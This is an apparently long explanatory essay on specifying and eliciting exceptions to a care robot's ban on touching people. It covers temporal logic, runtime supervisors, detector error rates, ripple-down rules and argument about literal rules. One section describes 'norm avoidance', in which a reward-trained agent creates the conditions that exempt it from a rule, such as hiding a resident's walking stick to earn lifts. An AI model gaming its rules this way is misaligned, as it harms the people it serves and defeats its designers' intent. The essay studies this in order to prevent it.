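The program lists obtaining consent and carrying out the examination as separate duties. Its output doesn't require consent to come first or make the examination depend on the patient's answer. A care robot with separate duties to obtain consent and lift a resident could lift the resident, ask permission afterwards and report both duties as done.

Temporal logic can express the missing order:

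¬touch W consent

The W means no touching until there is consent, and none at all if consent never comes. The request clause in version 2 has much the same effect, because the robot must have a request on record at the moment it touches someone.

Dennis and Perea del Olmo also found that their logic doesn't derive a duty to take the means from a duty to achieve the end. Given that a government ought to enable international travel and that vaccine passports would do so, it didn't derive that the government ought to introduce them. A care robot with a duty to clear an airway would need something besides the logic, such as a planner, to work out that it must first put down the tray it is carrying.

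### Checking each action as the robot runs

Makers can also leave the rules in defeasible form and apply them while the robot is working. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, did this for agents that learn by trial and error from numerical rewards. Before each action, a module called a normative supervisor translates the situation and the current rules into defeasible logic. It removes the forbidden actions and lets the agent choose the best of the rest. If every action breaks a rule, the supervisor looks for the least bad one. Because it repeats this reasoning each time, people can change the rules during operation, which they can't do with a "shield", a filter that engineers compute in advance from a temporal formula.

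But checking the next action doesn't ensure that a good action will be available later. Neufeld tested this with a small version of Pac-Man, in which the player collects food in a maze while avoiding a ghost. Eating a special pellet lets the player eat the ghost for extra points, but the agents' rules forbade eating the ghost. Some agents had only the supervisor, some were punished in training for breaking the rules, and some had both.

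| Agent | Games won | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 68.5% | 0.851 |
| Supervisor only | 46.6% | 0 |
| Punishment in training only | 82.0% | 0.142 |
| Both | 86.3% | 0.001 |

The supervisor alone stopped the violations but made the agent much worse at the game, because the agent had never learned to plan around the ban. Neufeld compares this to a car that finds out that a road is private only when it gets there, and then has to turn back. Training alone left too many violations to be acceptable for a rule such as a ban on touching. With both the supervisor and training, the agent ate one ghost in 1,000 games, when it collided with the ghost just as it ate the pellet.

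Neufeld then added an unconditional permission to eat the ghost. Agents trained under the new rules ate ghosts exactly as often as the agent with no rules. This behavior complied with the new rules, which shows that an overly broad exception can completely cancel a ban.

For the care robot, a supervisor would usefully supplement a proof. The proof can cover future situations under the frozen rules, and the supervisor can apply an urgent new restriction before the next proof is ready. The makers should be more reluctant to add permissions through the supervisor, because a mistaken permission could let the arm touch someone who doesn't want to be touched.

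### Ranking the rules instead of listing exceptions

Developers of automated vehicles face the same problem when a car must cross a solid line to avoid a pedestrian. In 2019, Andrea Censi and colleagues proposed "rulebooks" to handle it. Each rule has a score for how badly a planned trajectory breaks it, and a priority order ranks the rules but may leave some pairs unranked. In the simplest case, where every rule has its own rank, the car compares two trajectories by the highest-ranked rule on which their scores differ. The lane rule doesn't need an explicit exception for pedestrians, because avoiding a collision outranks staying in the lane.

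The care robot's makers could rank "prevent deaths" above "do not touch", which would cover choking and falling shelves without naming either. The verifier could then prove that the robot touches people only when every alternative scores worse under the ranking, but no longer that it touches them only in listed cases.

Strict ranking works badly when a small risk is always present. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler point out in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (2026) that an agent may then ignore its task and all its lower-ranked rules to reduce, even slightly, the risk of breaking the top one. Every step an elderly resident takes carries some risk of a fatal fall, so a robot that put preventing deaths strictly above everything else might hold the resident's arm all day.

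Neufeld and colleagues loosen the ranking so that a large improvement on a lower rule can outweigh a slight loss on a higher one. Their method tries different penalty sizes for breaking each rule and selects the behaviour that scores best on a user-defined measure. They report better overall performance in Pac-Man. For the care robot, however, someone would have to decide how much extra risk of death to accept in order to spare the resident an afternoon of having a robot hold their arm.

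### A good detector that is usually wrong

The compiled formula refers to known(E), the robot's record of an emergency, and the record may be wrong. Suppose that one encounter in 1,000 is an emergency. The robot's detector recognises 95 per cent of emergencies and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of other encounters. These numbers are invented, but they describe a detector that sounds good. In 100,000 encounters, the results would be:

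| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| No emergency | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

If the robot touches someone after every alarm, about 91 per cent of its contacts (999 of 1,094) are mistaken. False alarms outnumber real ones because ordinary encounters are much more common than emergencies. In a home with 20 encounters a day, the robot would wrongly touch someone about once every five days. If emergencies were ten times rarer, 99 per cent of the contacts would be mistaken. All these contacts satisfy the formula, because the robot had recorded an emergency each time.

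The makers can include the detector's error rates in the world model. A verifier could then prove that the robot touches someone by mistake in at most 1 per cent of encounters, but not that it never does. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) uses a probabilistic temporal logic to impose norms on learning agents, though it doesn't yet deal with conflicts between norms. Any such limit is only as reliable as the detector's measured error rates, and a detector tested in a bright laboratory may do worse in a dim bedroom.

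Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler avoid this difficulty by assuming that their agent is given the facts about each state. They acknowledge that this would be a strong assumption in many real-world problems.

### Which mistake is worse?

A detector may be worth acting on even if 91 per cent of its alarms are false. After an alarm, the chance of a real emergency is about 8.7 per cent, well above the 2 per cent threshold in the earlier choking example. Acting on the alarm does less expected harm than ignoring it if a missed emergency is more than about ten and a half times as bad as a mistaken contact.

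People would still not want a machine to give them abdominal thrusts every five days. A second check can greatly reduce the number of mistakes. Suppose the robot first asks "Can you breathe?" and the response rules out 95 per cent of the false alarms but also wrongly dismisses 2 per cent of the real emergencies. In 100,000 encounters, about 50 mistaken contacts and 93 justified ones remain, so the share of mistakes falls from 91 to 35 per cent. The check also adds a few seconds' delay and causes the robot to miss about two more emergencies.

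The makers should set the threshold separately for each exception. When the robot attempts a rescue on weak evidence, it should start with the least intrusive action that could work. When it is unsure whether the resident asked for help getting out of a chair, it should ask again and keep its arms still.

A default rule keeps the ban in force unless the detector raises an alarm, so a robot with a broken camera would treat a choking resident as though nothing were wrong. A failed sensor should therefore trigger a call to an operator.

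### Exceptions that the robot creates for itself

A robot might also create the condition that exempts it from a rule. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) calls this norm avoidance. During Covid-19 lockdowns, some people reportedly adopted dogs partly so that they could go outside to walk them. In one version of Pac-Man, the agent may not eat ghosts except to protect itself when it is next to an orange one. Since it earns points for eating ghosts, it has a reason to seek out the orange ones.

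If the care robot's training rewards it for every successful lift, it could learn to leave the resident's walking stick out of reach, so that the resident has to ask for help getting up. The request would be genuine, and the robot would satisfy version 2 of the rule.

Under Alcaraz's remedy, an agent is responsible for triggering an exception if another available action would have made the exception less likely to apply. The agent's first priority is to avoid violations, its second is to avoid using exceptions it is responsible for, and its third is reward. Alcaraz tested this method, two more elaborate ones and a reward-only agent on six small cases. In one, a tram may break the speed limit only if it is running late, so it waits at a stop to collect more passengers and then speeds. The reward-only agent behaved correctly in one case and the basic method in four. The most elaborate method,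 which lets an agent use an exception it triggered while pursuing another legitimate goal, behaved correctly in all six.

The six cases have no chance events, and Alcaraz decided what counted as correct in each. They show that the methods can work as intended in simple settings, but a home is much more complex.

Denying the robot an exception whenever it caused the need for one would be dangerous. If it knocks the resident over and the resident stops breathing, it should still help. Alcaraz's ordering would discourage the rescue unless failing to rescue someone counted as a violation, which would put rescue first. The makers should allow the rescue but forbid the conduct that made it necessary. The verifier could compare each action with standing still and reject designs in which the robot makes emergencies or requests for help noticeably more likely without a good reason. The makers should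 also stop rewarding the robot for lifts, which would remove its incentive to hide the walking stick.

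## How can concrete cases be used to find exceptions?

A verifier can check whether the care robot follows its rules in every situation the world model allows, but only a person can say when following a rule would be wrong. Since people recognise exceptions they fail to recall, the makers should describe particular situations to the resident and ask what the robot ought to do. They then need a way to turn each answer into a rule without contradicting earlier answers. They also need to choose the situations carefully, because a resident might judge a dozen in one sitting but not a thousand.

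### How an answer becomes a rule

In the 1980s, a program called Garvan ES1 added comments to patients' blood test reports at a medical research institute in Sydney. Its maintainers struggled to correct one rule without damaging others. That experience led to a method called ripple-down rules, based on an observation by Compton and Jansen that Compton explains in *Ripple Down Rules*. Experts can't say how they reach a conclusion. They can only justify it as correct, and they do so in a particular context. Similarly, the resident can probably say why choking is different from breakfast without being able to define an emergency.

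Richards (2009), in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research*, describes how the method works:

1. The system gives a verdict on a case.
2. The expert accepts the verdict or supplies the right one.
3. If the verdict was wrong, the expert compares the new case with the one stored alongside the faulty rule and names a feature that distinguishes them.
4. The system attaches a new rule, with that feature as its condition, as an exception to the faulty rule. It stores the new case with it.

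Later changes must preserve the verdicts of the stored cases, called cornerstone cases. The system considers a new exception only after the faulty rule has fired, so verdicts reached by other routes stay the same. The exception must also not apply to the faulty rule's cornerstone case. In the purest version of the method, nobody ever edits or deletes a rule. The reasoning is non-monotonic, and a rule's position determines its priority, as a rank does in a prioritised default logic.

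### Three rounds with the care robot

The makers start with one rule, "do not touch", and one cornerstone case, an ordinary breakfast. The resident is awake and breathing normally, has asked for nothing, and has no refusal of treatment on file.

In the first round, the makers describe a case in which the resident chokes while alone. The system outputs "do not touch", and the resident rejects this. The blocked airway distinguishes this case from the breakfast case, so the system adds an exception that permits touching when the airway is blocked.

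In the second round, the resident has slid to the floor, unhurt, and asks for help getting up. The airway is clear, so the verdict is again "do not touch", which the resident again rejects. This case differs from breakfast in that the resident is on the floor and has asked for help. Of these two differences, the resident names the request. If the resident had named being on the floor instead, the robot would lift anyone who lay down to stretch.

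In the third round, the resident is unconscious with a blocked airway and has refused treatment in writing. The exception from the first round produces the verdict "touch". The resident rejects it and, comparing the case with the earlier choking case, names the refusal. The rules now look like this, with the cornerstone cases in brackets:

- Do not touch (breakfast)
  - If the airway is blocked, touch (choking)
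    - If a refusal is on file, do not touch (unconscious after a refusal)
  - Otherwise, if the person has asked, touch (slid off the chair)

When the makers first added the refusal to their written list, they put it in the wrong place, and the robot could no longer help the resident out of a chair. Ripple-down rules avoid that mistake because the refusal modifies only the rule that produced the wrong verdict.

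The makers can compile the result for the verifier:

□(touch → (blocked ∧ ¬refused) ∨ (¬blocked ∧ request))

The formula reveals a gap. Suppose a resident with a refusal on file starts to choke, has a change of heart and reaches for the robot. The robot must stand back, because the system considers requests only when the airway is clear. In a fourth round, the makers describe this case and the resident adds an exception to the refusal. The formula then simplifies to

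□(touch → request ∨ (blocked ∧ ¬refused))

This is very close to the formula the makers built by hand, but the resident only had to judge four situations and name one feature in each.

### When one answer covers too much

The third round could have produced the wrong exception because its case differed from the choking case in two ways: the resident was unconscious and had refused treatment. If the resident had given "because I'm unconscious" as the reason, the system would have accepted it, since the person in the choking case was awake. The robot would then give abdominal thrusts to someone who was choking but stop when they passed out.

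A simple check is to show the resident another case that the new rule covers but that, apart from the chosen feature, has as little as possible in common with the first. Here, that would be an unconscious person who has not refused help. If the resident wants the robot to help in this case, "unconscious" was the wrong feature.

Software can look for such cases too. Compton, Preston and colleagues' *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* describes a system that recorded which values of each feature it had seen for each sequence of rules, and gave a warning when a new case had a value outside that record. In an early trial, researchers rebuilt 600 rules of a medical system by hand, and the warnings caught every error the system made during the rebuilding, but about 40 per cent of cases produced an unnecessary warning. In larger tests with simulated experts, the warnings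 caught many errors but not all, partly because the system checked each feature separately and could miss an unusual combination of familiar values.

So far, the choking rule has been applied only to an adult. A choking baby would trigger a warning, which is the right result because abdominal thrusts can injure a baby. The makers should run this check in simulation before they deliver the robot, because a robot next to a choking baby can't wait for them to reply.

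An expert can repair a rule that covers too much in two ways. In Richards's example, a system that learns to identify animals has the rule that anything with black spots is a leopard. When a spotted toad turns up, the expert can add an exception for animals with short back legs, or cancel the old rule with an exception that always applies and write a narrower rule for animals that have black spots and growl. The makers should prefer the second repair when the resident named the wrong feature. With the first, the robot keeps a bad permission, and somebody has to think of every exception to it.

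### What pathologists did with the method

Most of the practical evidence comes from laboratories. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* describes PEIRS, a system that wrote comments on chemical pathology results at a Sydney hospital from 1991 to 1995. A pathologist in training built it up to about 2,000 rules, adding all but 200 of them after it went into routine use. Customers of Pacific Knowledge Systems, a company that grew out of this work, use more than 800 sets of rules, the largest containing about 16,000 rules. Pathologists usually take a minute or two to add a rule. One set of 3,000 rules took about 28 hours of work in its first year and roughly ten hours or less in each later year.

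Compton, Peters and colleagues found from the company's logs, in *Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition*, that experts could add rules very quickly however large or old the rule base was. The experts also kept adding rules for years. If specialists in a single laboratory were still finding new exceptions that much later, the makers shouldn't expect to collect them all before delivery.

It is harder to say how often these systems were wrong. One laboratory that Compton describes wrote over 16,000 rules while processing more than 6 million reports, or about one rule for every 375 reports. But this figure includes only mistakes that somebody noticed and corrected, so the true error rate could be higher. Most of the figures also come from the company or people connected with it, such as Compton, who has a small shareholding.

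A pathologist is in a much better position than the resident to find exceptions. The pathologist works from real reports, with the test results on the screen, and reads similar ones every day. By the time pathologists decide to add a rule, they have usually spotted the feature that justifies it, which is why adding the rule takes so little time. The resident has to imagine someone choking and may never have seen it happen. Compton, Preston and colleagues observe that even experts' answers "become rather speculative" when the data fall outside their experience.

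Learning from mistakes is also riskier with the care robot. A pathologist checked PEIRS's comments and had a chance to catch a bad one before it did any harm. If the makers waited for the care robot to make its first mistake about choking, the resident could die.

A simulator can also supply concrete cases. In *Human-Centric Goal Reasoning with Ripple-Down Rules*, Brameld, Castro and colleagues (2024) used a simulation of a city after an earthquake. When the trainer disagreed with a decision, they could pause the simulation, rewind it to the mistake, choose a different goal and select the features that justified it. For example, the system initially did nothing about a firefighter trapped under rubble, so the trainer added a rule to dig out anyone who was buried. When the rules from a small test city were used on a map of Kobe, the trainer had to add one for clearing blocked roads with civilians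 trapped on them. The combined set then needed no changes for Montreal. This was a demonstration, and the researchers didn't measure how many more people the trained system saved. But a robot's makers could similarly show a resident an animation of the robot standing by while someone chokes, and stop it when the resident objects.

### Asking for more before suggesting anything

Before showing the resident any cases, the makers should find out how many exceptions the resident can name when encouraged. Bond and colleagues tested several kinds of encouragement on 295 MBA students listing their objectives for an internship. The students listed 6.4 objectives on average, then tried again with one of six instructions. Five of these began with a warning that people usually list fewer than half of their important objectives at first.

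| Instruction for the second attempt | Average number added | Students who added any |
|---|---|---|
| Review the list and add anything missing | 0.55 | 20% |
| Warning | 2.77 | 88% |
| Warning, with a request for at least three more | 3.08 | 87% |
| Warning, with a request for at least six more | 3.90 | 94% |
| Warning, with a request for at least nine more | 4.87 | 87% |
| Warning, with four categories to consider | 3.56 | 81% |

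Asking people to check their list produced almost no additions. Telling them that it was probably incomplete produced five times as many, and asking for a specific number produced even more. The students rated the added objectives about as important as the original ones, so they weren't just padding their lists.

The categories didn't reliably improve on the warning alone. In another experiment, 20 doctoral students listed objectives for choosing a dissertation topic, then received headings such as "personal objectives after graduating". The number of relevant objectives they had thought of then rose by over 30 per cent, but this may have been partly because they had a second chance to think. In a third experiment, Bond and colleagues divided 158 MBA students into three groups and gave one group headings from the start. That group wrote longer lists than the group without help, but later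 recognised just as many objectives that they had missed (7.9 on average).

Examples appear to make things worse. The remaining group saw four sample objectives at the top of the page and missed an average of 10.8. Memory research has found the same effect, in which seeing part of a list makes the rest harder to recall. Makers who open with an example such as "if you were choking" may get more medical emergencies but miss other kinds of exception, such as a falling shelf.

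The makers should therefore ask for exceptions without giving examples, then warn that the list is probably incomplete and ask for, say, four more. At that point they can offer headings such as emergencies, requests, accidental contact and instructions from other people. They can say that people miss about half of their objectives in other decisions, but they shouldn't claim the same for exceptions, because nobody has measured that.

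A resident trying to reach a target of four exceptions might invent one, and an extra exception loosens a ban on contact. The students' target didn't carry this risk, because an extra internship objective does no harm. The makers should treat each exception as a suggestion until the resident has judged a case where it applies.

### Changing one feature at a time

Social scientists often study judgements with vignettes, short descriptions of a situation that differ in a single detail, so that a change in the answer shows that the detail matters. In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) propose a way to produce many such cases for AI systems. They collected 33 legal questions that people might ask an AI, many from an online forum. In six workshops, 20 legal experts discussed which kinds of answer would be appropriate and what that depended on.

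One question came from the owner of a mobile game company who wanted a legal strategy. The experts thought the right kind of answer depended on factors such as whether children played the games, where the company operated and whether its advertisers also collected data. GPT-4 then rewrote the question to vary what the advertisers did. In the first version they collected no data, in the second they collected their own, and in the third they shared it with the company. Members of the public would then rate possible responses and correct any nonsense in the cases.

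Feng and colleagues describe a process but don't measure whether it makes an AI behave better. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, gives a reason why it might. The paper argues that it is hard to predict how a model will apply an abstract principle to a new case, whereas cases that vary along the same dimensions might lead the model to extrapolate along those dimensions. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, and the paper's author has since begun working with the team that proposed the method.

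For the care robot, carers, nurses and relatives could take the experts' place. If they named ten yes-or-no features, changing each in turn would produce ten variations on a starting case, far fewer than the 1,024 possible combinations. The result depends on the starting case, however. If the resident is sitting in a chair and asking for help, adding a written refusal doesn't change the verdict, and the makers might conclude that refusals don't matter. But if the resident is choking, the refusal reverses the verdict. The makers therefore need several quite different starting cases.

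The makers also need cases in which the robot should not touch the resident. People who are looking for exceptions tend to write cases that deserve one. After judging ten rescues in a row, the resident may have learned that "touch" is the expected answer and give it for the eleventh case too. The makers' questions would then have created an exception that the resident never wanted.

Balanced pairs are a check on this. Each case that might deserve an exception has a partner that lacks the important feature:

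| Might deserve an exception | Partner |
|---|---|
| The resident is choking | The resident is coughing but can speak |
| A loaded shelf is about to hit a visitor | An empty cardboard box is about to hit a visitor |
| A nurse and the patient both ask the robot to steady the patient's arm | The nurse asks, but the patient pulls away |

If the resident allows contact in both cases in a pair, the feature may not matter to them, or they may be agreeing to everything. The makers should ask why before writing a rule.

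### Working backwards from harm

The methods described so far rely on somebody thinking of each starting case. Requirements engineers, who work out what a system should do before anyone builds it, have a more systematic approach called obstacle analysis, which Axel van Lamsweerde and Emmanuel Letier set out in 2000. The engineer states a goal, negates it and looks for conditions that would make the negation true, then breaks these conditions down until they are specific enough to deal with.

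Suppose the resident says the ban on touching is there to stop people getting hurt. The makers negate this goal, which gives "somebody gets hurt", and ask how that could happen with a robot that never touches anyone. A person might be unable to breathe, lose their balance, or be hit by something such as a shelf, a door or a pan of hot water. The makers can describe each of these cases to the resident. If the ban was instead meant to spare people unwanted contact, the makers would have to start from that goal and would end up with different cases.

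The makers don't have to add an exception for every obstacle they find. Van Lamsweerde and Letier also consider preventing the obstacle or giving the job to somebody else. For example, screwing the shelf to the wall properly is better than delivering a robot that shoves visitors. The method's weakness, as with fault trees, is that a missing branch is easy to overlook.

The verifier can search for cases as well. Instead of checking only whether the robot obeys the ban, the makers can check whether obeying it keeps everyone alive:

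□¬touch → □¬dead

where "dead" means that somebody has died. The claim is false, and the verifier can produce a counterexample in which the resident chokes, the robot stays back and the resident dies. The makers then retell it: "You are eating lunch alone. Some food blocks your throat. The robot stays by the wall, and you die. What should it have done?" After correcting the rule, they run the check again and get a different story, until the resident accepts all the deaths that remain, such as one that follows a refusal of treatment.

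The verifier's counterexamples need to be retold as stories because people without technical training find the raw versions hard to read. The writer can slant a story, for example by mentioning a grandchild who finds the body, so someone else should compare it with the counterexample and remove anything the verifier didn't supply. The search also covers only dangers in the world model, so if no shelf in the model can fall, no counterexample will include a falling shelf.

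### Questions written by a language model

A language model can suggest cases that the world model leaves out and its makers haven't thought of. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 interviewed people for five minutes and then predicted their answers to new questions. The 388 participants each dealt with one of three subjects: which articles they would like to read, which email addresses a website should accept, or when, if ever, it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread.

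One study used GPT-4 to search for exceptions to a moral rule. Depending on the version of the study, GPT-4 described specific situations, asked yes-or-no questions or asked open questions. Five minutes of questions were enough to bring out conditions on when stealing was acceptable. One participant approved of stealing bread for a starving child, but not of stealing it because the shop was shut, since that would mean damaging the shop. Another would steal to feed their family, but not to get back at the company that made the bread.

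Some participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences instead. Interviews led to better predictions than the paragraphs in six of ten comparisons. Yes-or-no questions did better in all three subjects, although the difference for the bread could have been chance. Participants generally found interviews no more demanding than writing, and often less demanding. One person wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one that ended in ".edu". This is the same kind of lapse as when a resident says "never" and then accepts a rescue.

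Li and colleagues also checked whether the interviews had changed people's minds. They compared the final answers of people GPT-4 had interviewed with those of people who had only written a paragraph, and saw no shift. This is mildly reassuring about the risk of leading questions, but each group had only 20 to 30 people per subject, so a small shift could have gone unnoticed. A resident may also be questioned for far longer than the study's five minutes.

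The makers shouldn't replace the resident with a simulation to save time. When Li and colleagues had GPT-4 play people with various backgrounds, it imitated human answers well on articles and email addresses but not on the moral question about bread. Newer models have surpassed GPT-4, but the makers would need to test them on moral questions before using them in place of the resident.

### Questions whose answers would change the verdict

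A model can write endless questions, most of which make no difference. Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *ClarifyDelphi*, trained a model to ask the ones that do. Given a situation such as offering someone a cup of coffee, it writes a question, and a second model imagines two answers. One answer should support the usual verdict ("a colleague") and the other should weaken it ("a toddler"). A third model, Delphi, estimates how likely the act is to be bad, OK or good in light of each answer. The question earns the reward

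r = JSD(P_w ‖ P_s)

where P_w and P_s are Delphi's probabilities after the weakening and the supporting answer. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. "Who did you offer it to?" therefore earns more than "When did you offer it?"

People then judged situations and tried to think of two answers to each question, one that would support their judgement and one that would reverse it. They managed both for 44 per cent of the trained model's questions, compared with 34 per cent for a version without the reward. Questions beginning with "why" did better than most, at 37 per cent. "Why did you make this rule?" may therefore be among the most useful questions the makers can ask, and the answer also gives them the reason the resident never stated.

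A rival method wrote many questions and picked the one with the largest divergence. It scored higher than the trained model when measured with Delphi (0.259 to 0.191), but people could think of both kinds of answer to only 35 per cent of its questions. A question that changes a model's verdict may not change a person's, so the makers should test their questions on people before trusting a model's ranking.

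Before training the model, Pyatkin and colleagues paid people to write example questions and told them to avoid yes-or-no questions if possible. For example, if the situation involved coffee, "Do you intend to give it to a kid?" would be a leading question. Yet Li and colleagues got good results from yes-or-no questions. The makers can use both kinds, starting with an open question ("What would you want to know before deciding?") and then asking about specific features. They should also collect questions from several people, because when five people each wrote a question about the same situation, two or more of them asked exactly the same one only 10 per cent of the time.

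### Choosing the next case

The makers may soon have hundreds of possible cases. Pyatkin and colleagues' reward favours questions that could change the verdict, but it ignores how often a situation comes up and how much a mistake would matter. A simple score for a case includes all three:

score = n × p × h

Here n is how often the situation is likely to arise, p is the probability that the resident's answer will contradict the current rule, and h is the harm done each time the robot follows the current rule when the resident would have wanted something else. If one answer would settle several similar situations, n should count all of them. The makers ask about the case with the highest score, update the rule and recalculate the scores.

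The numbers below are invented. They cover 1,000 homes over a year and are based on the rule as it stood after the third round. One unit of harm is roughly a moment of unwanted contact.

| Case | n | p | h | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The resident stumbles without asking for help | 2,000 | 0.8 | 20 | 32,000 |
| The robot might brush a hand when passing a cup | 40,000 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2,000 |
| A choking resident with a refusal on file reaches for the robot | 0.2 | 0.9 | 10,000 | 1,800 |
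| A shelf is about to hit a visitor | 0.5 | 0.9 | 2,000 | 900 |
| An intruder attacks the resident | 0.01 | 0.5 | 10,000 | 50 |

Without a score, a meeting about robots that touch people could easily spend an hour on the intruder, because vivid cases come to mind first and are more fun to argue about. Should the robot steady someone who is losing their balance and hasn't had time to ask? This case has by far the highest score because stumbles are common and can break a hip, yet none of the makers' six original situations included it.

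The estimates will be rough, but the makers can check n against accident records and carers' diaries. If an estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten, a score of 2,000 can't be distinguished from one of 900. The makers should also ask about every case they can think of in which a mistake could kill someone, even if its score is low, because underestimating a tiny probability could push the case far down the list.

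The makers could also use the scores to decide when to stop a session. Feng and colleagues say that they are still looking for a way to tell when they have enough cases. One option is to stop when the highest remaining score is too low to justify taking more of the resident's time. However, this rule considers only cases already on the list, so the highest score may be low only because nobody has thought of the next important case.

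### Asking again in a different order

The order of the cases can affect the rules even if the resident would judge each case the same way in any order. Suppose the makers had described the written refusal before the ordinary choking case. The system would have returned "do not touch" and the resident would have agreed. Ripple-down rules store a case only when it leads to a change, so the system would not have stored the refusal. The choking case would then have led to the exception for a blocked airway, and the system's answer for the refusal would have changed to "touch" without anyone noticing.

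The system should store every case the resident judges, including those it already got right, and test them all after each change. A computer can test a few dozen cases instantly.

Kang, Preston and Compton, in *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules*, offer some evidence that more stored cases help. They used programs in place of human experts and built each set of rules nine times, with the same cases in different random orders. Error rates seemed to vary less with the version of the method that compares a new rule with several cornerstone cases than with the version that uses only one. However, they did no statistical tests, and a person, unlike a program, might get tired or try to be consistent with their last answer.

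The method in that study reduces the number of stored cases an expert must compare with a new case. The expert names a feature that separates the new case from one stored case. The system then drops every other stored case that the feature also excludes, and the expert compares the new case with one of those that remain. Compton and colleagues report that human experts usually had a precise enough rule after seeing two or three stored cases.

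The order of the cases may also change the resident's answers. Residents may be more willing to approve a lift from the floor if they have just approved a rescue, and may refuse both the lift and the rescue if they have just imagined a broken arm. The makers can repeat the most important cases a week or two later in reverse order, starting with the other case in each balanced pair. They should hide the earlier answers so that the resident judges each situation again instead of trying to match them.

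If the resident's answer changes, the makers should ask what the resident was thinking of each time. The resident may have pictured different situations, such as a gentle lift and a painful one, and the rule then needs another feature to tell them apart. If the resident is undecided, the makers shouldn't write a permanent exception yet. The robot can ask before each lift until the resident decides.

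## When should "never" be taken literally?

A resident can hear every case and still refuse every exception, as some people with protected values do. The makers might also want a rule without exceptions, even if the resident would allow some, because they doubt that the robot would use an exception well. Either reason could justify keeping the flat ban on touching, but only the makers' reason depends on how well the robot works.

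### The argument for obeying every time

The makers' argument has three premises:

1. Cases that deserve an exception are rare.
2. They are hard to recognise in the moment.
3. Wrongly claimed exceptions do more harm than missed ones.

On this argument, the robot should follow the rule every time, even when an exception looks justified. Someone who argues this way can accept that some exceptions would be right, because their claim is that the robot can't identify them reliably enough to gain by trying.

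Suppose 100 people tell a robot to hold down a struggling patient, and only 10 of them have a good reason. Suppose also that delaying a needed treatment does one unit of harm and wrongly holding someone down does three. A robot that always refuses does 10 units of harm, and one that always obeys does 270. A robot that grants all the good requests and refuses 90 per cent of the bad ones still wrongly holds down nine people, which does 27 units of harm. In this case, a robot with fairly good judgement does more harm than one that always refuses.

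The philosopher R. M. Hare gave a general version of this argument in *Moral Thinking* (1981). He imagined an archangel who has no bias and knows all the consequences of every act, and so could work out the best act each time without rules. People are short of time and information, and they easily persuade themselves that whatever suits them is justified. Hare therefore thought they should choose simple principles when they have time to think, and then be very reluctant to break them under pressure.

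The care robot's makers can divide the work in the same way, doing the critical thinking in advance so that the robot doesn't have to improvise in someone's home. But Hare favors simple principles partly because people have to learn them and remember them in a crisis. That reason applies less to a robot, which can store a hundred clauses as easily as one.

Frederick Schauer defended rules on similar grounds in *Playing by the Rules* (1991). His example is a restaurant that bans dogs because they annoy customers. The ban keeps out quiet dogs and does nothing about noisy children. A waiter who let in every dog that seemed quiet would be following the ban's purpose instead of the ban. This would work better if the waiter's judgement were perfect, but the owner may not trust it. With a firm rule, everyone also knows what to expect. *In Tribute* (Kendrick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2026), a collection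 in Schauer's memory, includes an essay that describes law as drawing bright lines through a messy world, partly for this predictability.

Schauer also noticed that the owner can reasonably want waiters to enforce the ban every time, while a waiter who is sure that a particular dog is quiet can reasonably want to let it in. A robot's makers can avoid this conflict by building it to simply obey.

Neither Hare nor Schauer thought "never" should always be taken literally. Hare allowed people to think a case through afresh when it was unusual enough, and Schauer thought a rule could keep most of its force and still give way to an especially strong reason.

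### Rescue, requests and restraint

The premises are true of some kinds of contact and false of others, so the makers should test them on each kind separately.

| Contact | Is a justified case rare? | Is it hard to recognise? | Which mistake is worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing a blocked airway | Yes | Easy to describe, harder to detect | Missing a real case |
| Helping the resident up on request | No | Usually not, and the robot can ask again | An unwanted lift, though a refused one also matters |
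| Comforting someone who is crying | Perhaps not | Yes | Touching someone who wants to be left alone |
| Holding down a patient who resists | Yes | Yes, since a visitor can pretend to be a nurse | Holding someone down wrongly |

All three premises hold for restraint, so the makers would do well to adopt "never hold down a person who is resisting" and mean it literally. The case for banning comforting is weaker because occasions for it may be common, but little is lost if the robot offers to phone a friend instead.

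The argument doesn't apply to requests. A resident who has trouble standing may want help several times a day, and a literal ban would do harm each time.

In the choking row, rescue is rare, as the argument requires, and a detector that seems accurate can still give mostly false alarms. But the last premise can be read in two ways. The argument works only if it means that all the mistaken contacts together are worse than all the missed emergencies together. Whether that is true depends on how many false alarms there are and how much harm each one does. Asking "Can you breathe?" first would reduce the number of false alarms. If the premise instead compares one mistaken contact with one missed emergency, it is false for choking, since a bruise is much less serious than a death.

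Because a blocked airway is easy to describe, the makers can also decide beforehand that it justifies contact. The robot then has to recognise choking but doesn't have to judge whether it justifies breaking a promise. Hare's worry that people talk themselves into exceptions applies to that judgement. His argument is therefore strong against exceptions the robot invents on the spot but much weaker against a clause its makers wrote and tested.

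### Where a literal ban does its damage

A literal ban on touching fails worst in the emergencies where a strong pair of arms would be most useful. In most homes nobody ever chokes while alone with the robot, so the ban does those residents no harm in an emergency, but in the few homes where somebody does, that person dies because the robot isn't allowed to touch them.

People may also give up on a rule that produces absurd results. After hearing that a robot stood by the wall while a resident choked to death, families might demand that the company remove the ban altogether, and residents would then lose the ban's protection on ordinary days. Nobody has tested this with care robots, but people do take the batteries out of smoke alarms that go off whenever they make toast.

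A defender of literal rules can reply that this reaction is partly a mistake. Newspapers would report a death caused by the ban but not the broken arms that robots would have caused without it, so the public could turn against a rule that was doing more good than harm. That's a good reason not to loosen the ban on restraint after a single reported death. This argument is much weaker for choking, where the makers can prevent the absurd result by adding one clause and leaving the rest of the ban alone.

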